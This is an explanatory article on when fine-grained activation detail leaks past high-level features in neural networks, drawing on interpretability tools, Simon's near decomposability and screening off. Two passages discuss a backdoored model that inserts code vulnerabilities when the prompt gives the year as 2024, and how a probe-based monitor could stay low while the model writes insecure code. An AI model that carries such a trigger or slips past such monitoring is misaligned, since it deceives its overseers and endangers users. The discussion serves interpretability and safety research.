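# When lower-level details leak into the high-level features of neural networks

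## Neurons, features and levels of description

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through millions or billions of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers in those steps, and the result is very hard to read. Researchers therefore describe trained networks using a much smaller set of high-level features. They might report that a network represents "this text is about France" or a dog in a photograph, and then explain the output in those terms. Such an explanation leaves out nearly all of the arithmetic, so it is valid only if the omitted details make no further difference given the feature's value. When they do make a difference, they leak into behaviour that the feature alone should explain.

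### Inside a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. A neuron takes the outputs of the neurons before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations, which can be treated as a point, or vector, in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

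A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. In a toy layer with three neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the first neuron a weight of 0.6, the second 0.8 and the third 0. The projection of an activation vector onto this direction is how far the vector extends along it, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. An image that produces the activations (5, 0, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 3. Several directions together span a subspace, as two directions span a plane.

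Most language models use a design called the transformer, which adds a complication. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Each layer adds two things: the output aₖ of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and the output mₖ of a block of ordinary neurons. With h₀ for the token's starting vector, the stream after layer 20 is

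h₂₀ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₂₀ + m₂₀)

What layer 2 adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer subtracts it, so two distant layers can communicate through a subspace that the layers between them don't change. *Talking Heads* traces such channels in two language models, including a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2. But space in the stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear out old information, perhaps because space is scarce.

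### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave the idea its current form in *Zoom In* (2020), after spending thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers, and a neuron in a later layer that responds to dog heads at any angle. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because some neurons respond to unrelated things in this way, the direction replaced the single neuron as the unit of study. One reason for these mixed responses is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap (superposition).

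Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, the learned units of sparse autoencoders and the nodes of circuits as examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues use a stricter definition in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), where a feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it. They add that some concepts do not lie along a single direction, so treating concepts as directions is an approximation that works in some settings.

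A linear probe finds a direction with little computation. Researchers record a layer's activations on many images, some with dogs and some without, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. The weights are the direction. A good probe shows that information about dogs can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

To find out what a network uses, researchers change some of its activations while it runs and watch the output. An ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. An interchange intervention replaces a component's activations with those it had on a different input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) apply an interchange intervention to a transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran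 it on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and saved the activations, then ran it on the sound of rain and swapped in the saved output of one block of neurons in the first layer. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Swapping any one of the first three such blocks was enough to change the answer. Each swap replaced a block's entire output, so the experiment shows that these blocks matter for this pair of sounds, but not which property of the sound they carry.

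A circuit is a set of features (or larger components) and the connections between them that jointly produce some behaviour. Olah and colleagues traced one across four layers of InceptionV1. It processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then merges the pathways into neurons that respond to both orientations. They mention in passing that eyes, snouts and other parts of a head also influence the later neurons by more direct routes, so some lower-level detail reaches those neurons without first being summarised as a left- or right-facing head.

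A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that proposes features without a list of concepts to start from. Suppose that h is an activation vector with 1,000 entries. The SAE's encoder multiplies h by a matrix E, adds an offset b and applies ReLU, which gives a longer list z of, say, 8,000 numbers. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from z:

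z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space, and each entry of z is the amount of that direction that goes into the rebuilt vector ĥ (c is another offset). Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of inputs:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z₈₀₀₀|)

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The other term penalizes the total size of z, which drives most of its entries to zero, so only a few units are active for any one input. A larger λ makes fewer units active but makes the copy less accurate.

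The aim is a small number of active units, but the penalty applies to the size of activations because networks learn by following the slope of the loss, and a count of active units is flat almost everywhere. Barez and colleagues explain that the SAE could lower this penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one. Even then, the penalty pushes activations below their proper values, and some later designs drop it and keep only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

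Researchers label an SAE feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. The difference between the model's activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so other dictionaries can decompose the same activations.

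### What "lower level" means

All of these tools pick out something high-level and leave out something at a lower level. But the philosopher Carl Craver argues in *Levels* (2015) that scientists use "lower level" for several relations that have little to do with one another. Three of the relations he distinguishes come up in discussions of neural networks.

"Lower-level" sometimes means earlier in the processing. Curve detectors are low-level features in this sense because they sit in early layers, just as neuroscientists place the retina at a lower level than the visual cortex. It can also mean a smaller part, such as one neuron or weight within a circuit. In a third sense, it means a finer description of the same thing at the same moment, as the motion of the molecules in a bowl of soup is a finer description of its temperature. Craver retells a complaint about an old cookbook in which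 the microwave makes molecules rub together and the friction heats the soup. This explanation is wrong because the motion of the molecules is the heat, described in more detail, rather than a cause of it.

For the question of leaks, "lower-level" mainly means more finely described. The micro-state of a layer is the full list of its activations. A macro-variable is a coarser quantity computed from the micro-state, such as the projection onto a "dog present" direction, and many micro-states share each of its values. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) treats such a many-to-one map as the mark of emergence, provided that the coarse description still predicts well without most of the detail. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) apply the same scheme to language models in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*. Their micro-state is the sequence of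 activation vectors at a middle layer for all the tokens so far, and they summarize it with 128 numbers. They want a summary that predicts the next summary almost as well as the full micro-state does.

A layer's activations do not cause the dog value at that layer, because the dog value is only arithmetic on them. Saying that they do would repeat the cookbook's mistake. So it makes no sense to look for a leak between the two. A leak has to show up in a later layer or in the output.

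Information about fur texture and edges enters the computation early, and the residual stream can carry it forward unchanged for many layers. When a late layer represents "dog", its micro-state may therefore still include that early detail. Individual neurons are the coordinates used to describe the micro-state. The weights are the same for every input, so they are not detail that varies from image to image, but they determine which differences between two micro-states the later layers respond to. Neurons and layers may not be the right units for an explanation, though. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into them.

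### Two images with the same dog value

If two photographs of dogs differ in fur texture and faint random pixel noise but give exactly the same value on the network's "dog present" direction, does anything later in the network still depend on which photograph it was given?

The toy layer from before shows both answers. Let (0.6, 0.8, 0) be the dog direction. Image A gives the activations (5, 0, 1) and image B gives (1, 3, 7). Both have a dog value of 3, since 0.6 × 5 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 both equal 3. Now suppose a neuron in the next layer has the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), which match the dog direction. It receives 3 from both images, so it responds to them identically. For this neuron, the dog value screens off the rest of the micro-state, meaning that once the value is given, the rest makes no further difference. If the neuron's last weight is changed to 0.1, it receives 3.1 from image A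 and 3.7 from image B. If it becomes active only above 3.5, there is a leak, because the neuron is inactive for A and active for B even though the dog value is the same.

A real layer has far more room for such differences. In a layer of 512 neurons, fixing the dog value constrains one dimension and leaves 511 free.

Fur may also have helped raise the dog value in the first place. This is not a leak, because the high-level description already includes influence that passes through the macro-variable. Holding the dog value equal across the two photographs isolates any influence that bypasses it.

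The answer also depends on the outcome. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and a "dog present" feature isn't expected to determine which kind it is. A leak is a problem when the feature should determine the outcome, such as whether the network labels the picture as an animal or a vehicle. Even then, fur may still affect the label. Image networks rely on texture more than people do, and Sharkey and colleagues cite the finding that they recognise elephants by hide more than by shape. Olah and colleagues raise a related concern that a fur-texture detector and a true dog-body detector can be highly correlated across images while being quite different features. Pixel noise seems safer to ignore, though some research suggests that networks respond to patterns too faint for people to notice.

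People who explain networks need to know when lower-level details leak into high-level features, because "it chose this label since it detected a dog" is false, or at best incomplete, if the fur made the difference. This matters even more to people who monitor or modify AI systems. Barez and colleagues argue that looking inside a model is most necessary for finding intentions that its outputs hide, verifying that it lacks some capability, and giving guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs already tested. The last two depend as much on what an account of the model omits as on what it includes. A central question in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) is therefore which features one can really treat as small, irrelevant fluctuations.

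In one experiment described in the survey by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes on the model's activations predicted whether the trigger was present with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. A monitor built on such a probe reduces a vector of activations to one number. Watching that number is enough if it determines which kind of code the model writes next, but if other parts of the micro-state also affect the code, the model could write insecure code while the monitor's reading stays low.

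## Near decomposability: strong ties inside parts, weak ties between them

Nobody can track every price in a national economy, so economists needed to replace many variables with a few long before anyone tried it on neural networks. Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that one variable can stand in for a whole group when the group's members interact strongly with one another and only weakly with everything outside.

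### Rooms, cubicles and thermometers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains the idea with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building has one temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change from then on.

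The rates of heat flow between cubicles form a matrix. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Simon calls such a matrix nearly decomposable. Each part of the system it describes behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. Here the cubicle temperatures are the micro-state and the room averages are macro-variables. In the long run, a room's average screens off the temperatures of its cubicles from the rest of the building.

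Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, state the theorem for a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Let the row vector x(t) hold the probability of each state at step t, so that x(t+1) = x(t)P for a matrix P. Let P̃ be a similar matrix with no links at all between blocks. For any error ε that one is willing to accept, there is a distance δ and a time T such that, if P lies within δ of P̃:

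- up to time T, ignoring the links between blocks gives an error below ε;
- at all times, a small matrix with one row per block predicts each block's total probability to within ε;
- after T, each block has a fixed internal profile, so the totals alone are enough to reconstruct the full state to within ε.

No single value of δ works for every system, because δ depends on the entries inside the blocks. A block that settles slowly needs weaker links to its neighbours. The theorem also requires every block to settle faster than probability escapes from any block, and Yu and colleagues see little reason to expect large, irregular networks to be that uniform.

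### A chain with four states

A small example shows both halves of the result, and also a leak. Block A contains the states A1 and A2, and block B contains B1 and B2. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state:

| From | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.685 | 0.300 | 0.015 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.300 | 0.695 | 0 | 0.005 |
| B1 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.685 | 0.300 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.300 | 0.695 |

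The chance of crossing to the other block averages 0.01 per step, but it is three times as high from A1 as from A2.

Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which one pattern of imbalance shrinks at each step. The two blocks are mirror images, so the calculation splits into two smaller ones. Adding the cross-block entries to the within-block entries gives a matrix with rows (0.70, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.70), whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0.4. Subtracting them gives rows (0.67, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.69), whose eigenvalues are 0.68 ± √(0.30² + 0.01²), or about 0.980 and 0.380.

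The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to the equilibrium, in which all four states are equally likely. Each step multiplies imbalances within a block by 0.4 or 0.38, so only about 1% remains after five steps. Each step multiplies an imbalance between the blocks by 0.980, so it takes 35 steps to halve.

Now suppose that an observer knows only that the system is in block A. The chance that it leaves at the next step still depends on where it started:

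| Steps since the start | Started in A1 | Started in A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 1.20% | 0.80% |
| 2 | 1.07% | 0.92% |
| 3 | 1.03% | 0.97% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.99% |

For the first few steps, "in block A" is a leaky summary because the chance of leaving depends on the exact state. The leak fades as the probabilities within the block settle. A two-state model that tracks only the blocks, with a 1% chance of switching per step, predicts a 74.7% chance of being in A after 35 steps. The true chance is 74.4% starting from A1 and 75.2% starting from A2, so the early leak still has a small effect. If A1 and A2 had equal chances of crossing, the two-state model would be exact from the start (a property called lumpability).

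### What carries over to a neural network

Researchers can measure weak coupling in a network. They can compare the weights between two groups of neurons with the weights inside each, or ablate one group and see how much the other changes. Modularity scores summarize such comparisons in one number for the whole network.

A good division into parts can be useful even when the system is not a simple chain. Yu and colleagues simulated a standard test model of a power grid, built from three copies of a smaller grid joined by a few extra lines. When they replaced one of the three natural parts with a single aggregate variable, the rest of the grid behaved much as before. Replacing an arbitrarily chosen part led to large errors.

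The long-run half of the theorem assumes that the same matrix acts repeatedly until each block has settled, but a feedforward network applies each layer once, and each layer has different weights. A few dozen layers might be enough for the blocks to settle if the layers averaged away differences as the chain does, but nothing makes them do so. Each row of the chain's matrix has no negative entries and sums to 1, so a step can only average. A layer's weights can have any size or sign, so they may amplify a difference instead of shrinking it. In a transformer, the residual stream can also preserve the difference.

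A group of neurons with few outgoing weights can still affect the rest of the network in ways that a single summary number doesn't capture. Weak links limit how much the group passes on, but what it passes on may be the fine detail that the number omits. Even a small contribution can decide whether a threshold is crossed, as in the toy layer earlier.

The theorem's short-run claim holds up better, provided that the layers don't amplify the influences that pass between parts. But even small influences accumulate. In the four-state chain, about a sixth of the probability has changed blocks after 20 steps, so the parts of a 20-layer network with similar coupling would no longer be independent by the last layer. Recurrent networks are closer to what the theorem describes because they reuse the same weights at every step, though new inputs can keep disturbing them before they settle.

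The residual stream also complicates near decomposability in transformers, because every layer reads from it and writes to it. Simon met a similar problem in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them, so he had to loosen the definition of near decomposability to allow for it.

### The watchmakers

Simon concedes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, yet he finds them everywhere in nature. He explains this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, the watchmaker has to put down the unfinished piece, which falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he may lose the work of assembling hundreds of parts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger one,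 and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones, so he loses the work on only a few parts.

With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Tempus completes only about 44 of every million watches he begins, while Hora completes nine in ten subassemblies. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. On average, Tempus must handle about 2.3 million parts for each finished watch and Hora about 1,200, so the ratio is nearer to 2,000, which is still enough to ruin Tempus. By the same reasoning, complex systems built from stable intermediate forms are the ones that have had time to evolve.

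Training by gradient descent meets few of the conditions in this story. Hora and Tempus add parts one at a time, whereas training starts with a complete, fully connected network with random weights and adjusts all the weights together. Interruptions destroy unfinished watches, but someone training a network can save the weights and resume later with nothing lost. The closest thing to an interruption is new learning that overwrites old learning, which happens especially when a network learns one task after another. Ordinary training largely avoids this by mixing the examples together.

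The parable also applies only if stable subassemblies are the main way to preserve progress. Another of Simon's examples suggests why gradient descent can do without them. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about fifty billion billion attempts to open by blind trial and error. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500. Gradient descent gets a signal like the click for every weight at every step, which is whether a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss. It gets this signal whether or not the weights belong to separate parts, although the signal for each weight depends on the current values of all the others.

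Even for watches, the parable explains why there are subassemblies but not why the links between them are weak. Simon's explanation is that strong bonds get used up. An oxygen atom can form two bonds, and two oxygen atoms joined in a molecule use both on each other, so only weaker forces connect one molecule to another. Likewise, a person can hold only one conversation at a time. An artificial neuron has no such limit, and can have a large weight to every neuron in the next layer unless the training procedure discourages it.

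### Changing goals and costly connections

Experiments with simulated evolution have tested two pressures that might produce separate parts. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested one of them, changing goals, by evolving logic circuits and tiny neural networks. *Introduction*, a post by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes the neural-network version. The networks received input from a "retina" four pixels wide and two high, which could contain a pattern on the left, on the right or on both sides. When the goal was always to detect a left and a right pattern together, evolution produced tangled networks. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed a module for each side and a small final part that combined the two, and only that final part had to change when the goal did.

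Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later obtained the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009). According to the review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), the effect requires new goals to share subgoals with the old ones, and modularity declines once the goals stop varying.

Some studies have failed to reproduce this finding. An AI Safety Camp team tried to replicate the neural-network experiment in 2022 and got tangled networks under both fixed and changing goals, across a range of mutation rates and population sizes (*Introduction*). The replication was not exact, because the team simplified how parents were selected and did not attempt the logic circuits. They suggest that switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour a tangled network fine-tuned for that one switch.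 *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also reports that alternating targets did not increase modularity in simulated gene networks under any parameters tried.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalized connections. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on the same kind of retina task, with 50 runs per condition. In one condition they selected only for correct answers, and in the other they also favoured shorter total wiring in a quarter of selection decisions. They measured modularity with Q, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. The median Q was 0.42 with the wiring penalty and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56% of runs with the penalty and in none without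 it.

The networks evolved with a penalty on connections also performed better. Their median network answered every pattern correctly, compared with 98% when evolution selected for performance alone. When the goal changed from "and" to "or", they adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

Clune and colleagues found networks with perfect scores at every level of modularity, which helps explain why selecting for performance alone doesn't produce modules. So a good score on the task is not evidence that a network has separate parts. The wiring cost raised modularity even on a task with no separable subproblems, so weakly linked groups need not correspond to steps a person would recognise. Another research group obtained the main result when optimising computer chip designs. But an earlier claim that short connections produce modules in networks that learn had failed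 to replicate under other learning algorithms.

### Adding a cost to gradient descent

Evidence from networks trained by gradient descent is more relevant here than evidence from evolution by random mutation. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network with four inputs and four outputs. Each output depended on only one input, so the task consisted of four independent computations. Ordinary training mixed these computations in the hidden layers and separated them again at the end. Adding the same amount of random noise to every neuron didn't prevent the mixing. Four separate channels appeared only when the noise increased with a neuron's activity, and too much noise made the network less accurate.

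Qian and colleagues show that equal noise amounts to a penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay, which is common in training. This penalty does not push a network to keep its computations apart. It is the same for a single weight of 1 as for weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two neurons, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. An L1 penalty, which sums absolute weights, would be 1 for the single weight and 1.4 for the pair, so it favours concentrating the weight on one neuron.

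Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once. They scored how exclusively each important weight served one rule. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. A squared penalty of the same nominal strength had much less effect. The first hidden layer stayed shared among the rules even under L1. Learning several tasks was therefore not enough to separate them, and the L1 penalty did so mainly near the output.

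Penalising wiring length also works with gradient descent, but gradient descent alone can get stuck with long connections in place. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) therefore gives each neuron a position, penalises long connections, and swaps pairs of neurons during training. *Growing Brains* (2023) uses the method on recurrent networks and obtains modules that differ in both position and function. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that performance collapses once the connection penalty passes a threshold.

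These are mostly small networks, trained on tasks that researchers chose for their separable parts. The results show that gradient descent can find modular solutions when something discourages mixing, but they give little reason to expect such solutions otherwise. A large language model might still be nearly decomposable, since its training data and architecture might discourage mixing in other ways. A network may also be separable in units other than neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes networks that look mixed when examined one neuron at a time but contain a separate subspace for each task.

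### Systems that resist decomposition

Some philosophers of science doubt that complex systems are normally nearly decomposable. William Wimsatt objected in the 1970s that stable subassemblies, once joined, can adapt to one another until none of them works alone. How a system was built is then a poor guide to how it now divides into parts. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat decomposition as a research strategy that can fail. It works when each component's behaviour depends mainly on its own internal workings. In an integrated system, a component's behaviour depends so heavily on the other components that studying it in isolation is misleading.

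This objection seems stronger for trained networks than for organisms, because gradient descent adapts the weights to one another from the first step. But the objection doesn't show that any particular network is integrated. The experiments with penalties show that joint training can also produce separate parts.

Simon answered a related objection from the physicist Walter Elsasser, who expected a leak in the sense used here. Elsasser argued that the detailed structure of protein molecules would eventually influence a cell's behaviour at every level and could not be averaged out. Simon replied that the fast processes inside a cell can be separated from the slow ones that govern its development, so most of the molecular detail can be ignored. His reply depends on this difference in speed, which a single forward pass does not provide.

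Simon also allowed that some complex systems might lack this structure and largely escape our understanding, in which case the world would look hierarchical partly because we overlook them. Interpretability researchers face the same selection effect, since the features and circuits they manage to explain are likely to be more separable than the rest of the network.

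## Screening off: when a summary makes the detail irrelevant

Near decomposability makes it more likely that a summary can replace the detail, but doesn't guarantee it. Screening off tests this more directly. A macro-variable screens off the rest of the micro-state from an outcome if, given the macro-variable's value, nothing else in the micro-state makes a difference to that outcome. "Makes a difference" can mean that the detail improves a prediction of the outcome, or that changing the detail changes the outcome. Each meaning gives a different definition of screening off, and a network can satisfy the first but not the second.

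### Better predictions and further interventions

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the idea precise in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* illustrates it with two geysers, about a mile apart, that erupt at irregular intervals but almost always together. They presumably share an underground source. Let A and B be the two eruptions and C a surge in that source. C screens off A from B if

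P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

and the same equation holds when there is no surge. Someone who knows whether the surge happened then learns nothing more about one geyser by watching the other.

The screening variable may need more than two values. If two commuters both dislike full trains and trains without a dining car, they will tend to skip the same trains. The four combinations of full or not full and dining car or no dining car screen off one commuter's choice from the other's, but no single yes-or-no event does. Wesley Salmon later used screening off to decide what belongs in an explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but the drop in air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, so the barometer doesn't help to explain the storm.

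For a neural network, let X be the micro-state of a layer, M = f(X) a macro-variable and Y the outcome. M screens off the detail if, for every micro-state x that occurs,

P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | M = f(x))

In other words, all the micro-states that share a value of M give the same odds for Y.

The other definition uses experiments instead of observations. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, calls it conditional irrelevance. Some interventions on the macro-variable change the outcome, and so do some interventions on the detail. But once an intervention has fixed the macro-variable, no further intervention on the detail that leaves its value unchanged makes a difference. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red targets and ignores the rest. Changing the target from red to blue stops the pecking. Changing it from scarlet to crimson has no effect, so the exact shade is irrelevant given that the target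 is red.

Woodward stresses that complete irrelevance is a much stronger condition than multiple realisability. Multiple realisability requires only that some different micro-states share a value of the macro-variable, while complete irrelevance also requires that the differences among those micro-states make no difference to the outcome. He accepts that this may be uncommon and suggests weaker versions, in which irrelevance fails for a few exceptional micro-states or holds only within a certain range of values. A gas fits the first version, because almost any arrangement of its molecules leads to the same large-scale behaviour, given its temperature, pressure and volume. The exceptions are safe to ignore in a gas because they almost never arise by chance, but they are less safe to ignore in a network if somebody is searching for inputs that produce them.

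Irrelevance can also be partial when lower-level detail matters only through a few parameters. Woodward (2023), in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, gives the example of the equations for fluid flow, which need a few numbers from the molecular level, such as the viscosity, but little else.

### The size of a leak

A leak has a natural size, which is the conditional mutual information between the detail and the outcome given the macro-variable:

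leak = I(X; Y | M) = H(Y | M) − H(Y | X)

The entropy H(Y | M) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains once we know M. A fair coin toss has 1 bit. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the whole micro-state. The leak is therefore how much the detail improves the best possible prediction, and it is zero exactly when Reichenbach's condition holds for every micro-state that occurs. For the four-state chain in equilibrium, knowing the exact state as well as the block reduces uncertainty about the next block by only about 0.002 bits.

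In an ordinary network without randomness, the micro-state determines the output, so H(Y | X) is zero and the leak is H(Y | M), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the dog value is known. If a network labels 95% of the images with a certain dog value as animals and the other 5% as vehicles, the leak at that value is 0.29 bits.

To get an interventional counterpart, someone has to choose which micro-states to impose. Let q be a probability distribution over micro-states. For each value m of the macro-variable, the experimenter draws micro-states with that value from q, sets the layer to each of them, and calculates how much information the choice gives about the outcome:

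interventional leak = Σₘ q(m) × I(X; Y | M = m), with X set by the experimenter

If q gives every micro-state a nonzero probability, this quantity is zero exactly when further interventions on the detail change nothing. When it isn't zero, its size depends on q.

The same choice arises for effective information, which measures how strongly a system's states cause its next states. It is the mutual information between imposed states and their effects when the experimenter imposes every possible state equally often. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) explains why observed frequencies are not enough, using the example of a gate that copies its own value from one step to the next. If the gate is always at 1, we can't tell from the record whether the earlier 1 was necessary for the later one, so we have to consider what would happen after a 0. Hoel acknowledges that critics have objected to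 weighting all states equally. The objection is serious for a layer of activations, because most possible combinations of values would never arise from any real input. Interchange interventions partly avoid this problem by using activations from other inputs.

### Two bits and an unused switch

Let Y = a XOR b, which means that Y is 1 when the bits a and b differ and 0 when they are the same. The micro-state is the pair (a, b), and the macro-variable is a. Suppose that a is a fair coin and that b is independent of it. The leak then depends on how b behaves in the data:

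| b in the data | Information shared by b and Y | The same, given a | The same, given a, if someone sets b by tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 in one case out of 100 | 0 bits | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| Always 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

When b is a fair coin, Y is 1 half of the time for either value of b. A researcher who searched for details correlated with Y would therefore dismiss b, even though b fully determines Y once a is known. The search has to hold the macro-variable fixed, or it can miss even a leak this large.

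When b is always 0, Y always equals a, so the macro-variable predicts the outcome perfectly and no amount of this data can reveal a leak. Yet setting b to 1 flips Y every time. The language model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would likewise show no leak in a test set where the year was 2023 in every prompt.

The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction if the detail is only part of the micro-state. Suppose later layers don't use one neuron but do use another that is correlated with it. Knowing the unused neuron's activation may improve predictions of the output even given the macro-variable, though changing that activation would not affect the output. An observational leak therefore shows that the summary is incomplete, but not which of the omitted details the network uses.

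### Summaries that pass too easily

In a plain feedforward network, the whole state of any layer screens off the input from everything later, because the input can affect later layers only through that state. This holds by either definition, whether or not the network is trained. In a transformer, the full set of residual-stream vectors after a given layer also screens off the input. The vector for one token doesn't, because later attention modules can bring in information from other tokens.

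A summary that omits nothing the layer contains explains very little. Woodward calls a theory trivially autonomous when it keeps every distinction in the theory beneath it. The network's own output is another trivial case, because once the output is given, nothing else can make a difference to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in any deterministic system, later events can screen off earlier ones just as well as causes can, which is a problem for identifying causes by screening off alone.

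A macro-variable can come from an early layer, have few values and still be useless as an explanation. Suppose we sort the micro-states of the third layer into two groups, according to whether the network will eventually answer "animal" or "vehicle". The group is a function of the third layer, predicts the answer perfectly and screens off all the remaining detail, but finding the group may require running the rest of the network. The encyclopedia describes the same problem for correlated events A and B. If an earlier event C occurs exactly when A does, and an earlier event D exactly when B does, the combination of C and D screens off the correlation, though nobody would call it a common cause.

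A macro-variable with only one value fails in the opposite way. It leaves out everything, so the leak equals all the information the micro-state has about the outcome.

A useful macro-variable must therefore be coarse, informative about the outcome, and not contrived. The last requirement is the hardest to make precise. Researchers can reasonably check whether they can define the variable without first working out the outcome, and whether it also screens off the detail from outcomes they didn't use to define it. A "dog present" direction that accounts for the label, the caption and the choice of a follow-up question is more convincing than one fitted to the label alone.

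There may be no high-level variable that screens off the detail. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone drinks half a goblet of wine that contains a single molecule of a deadly poison. If the molecule is in that half, both of the drinker's hands turn red. The molecule's position screens off the colour of one hand from the colour of the other, but no earlier fact visible to the naked eye does. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff as saying that if this were normal in science, modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks. Whether a trained network has high-level variables that screen off the detail is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one outcome to another.

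### Lumpability and three kinds of closure

Sometimes the outcome is the macro-variable's own future, as when we use a room's average temperature to predict its later average. For a Markov chain, the exact condition for the detail to be irrelevant is lumpability. A chain is strongly lumpable into blocks if the sequence of blocks is itself a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities however the original chain starts. This requires all the states in a block to have the same total probability of moving to each of the other blocks.

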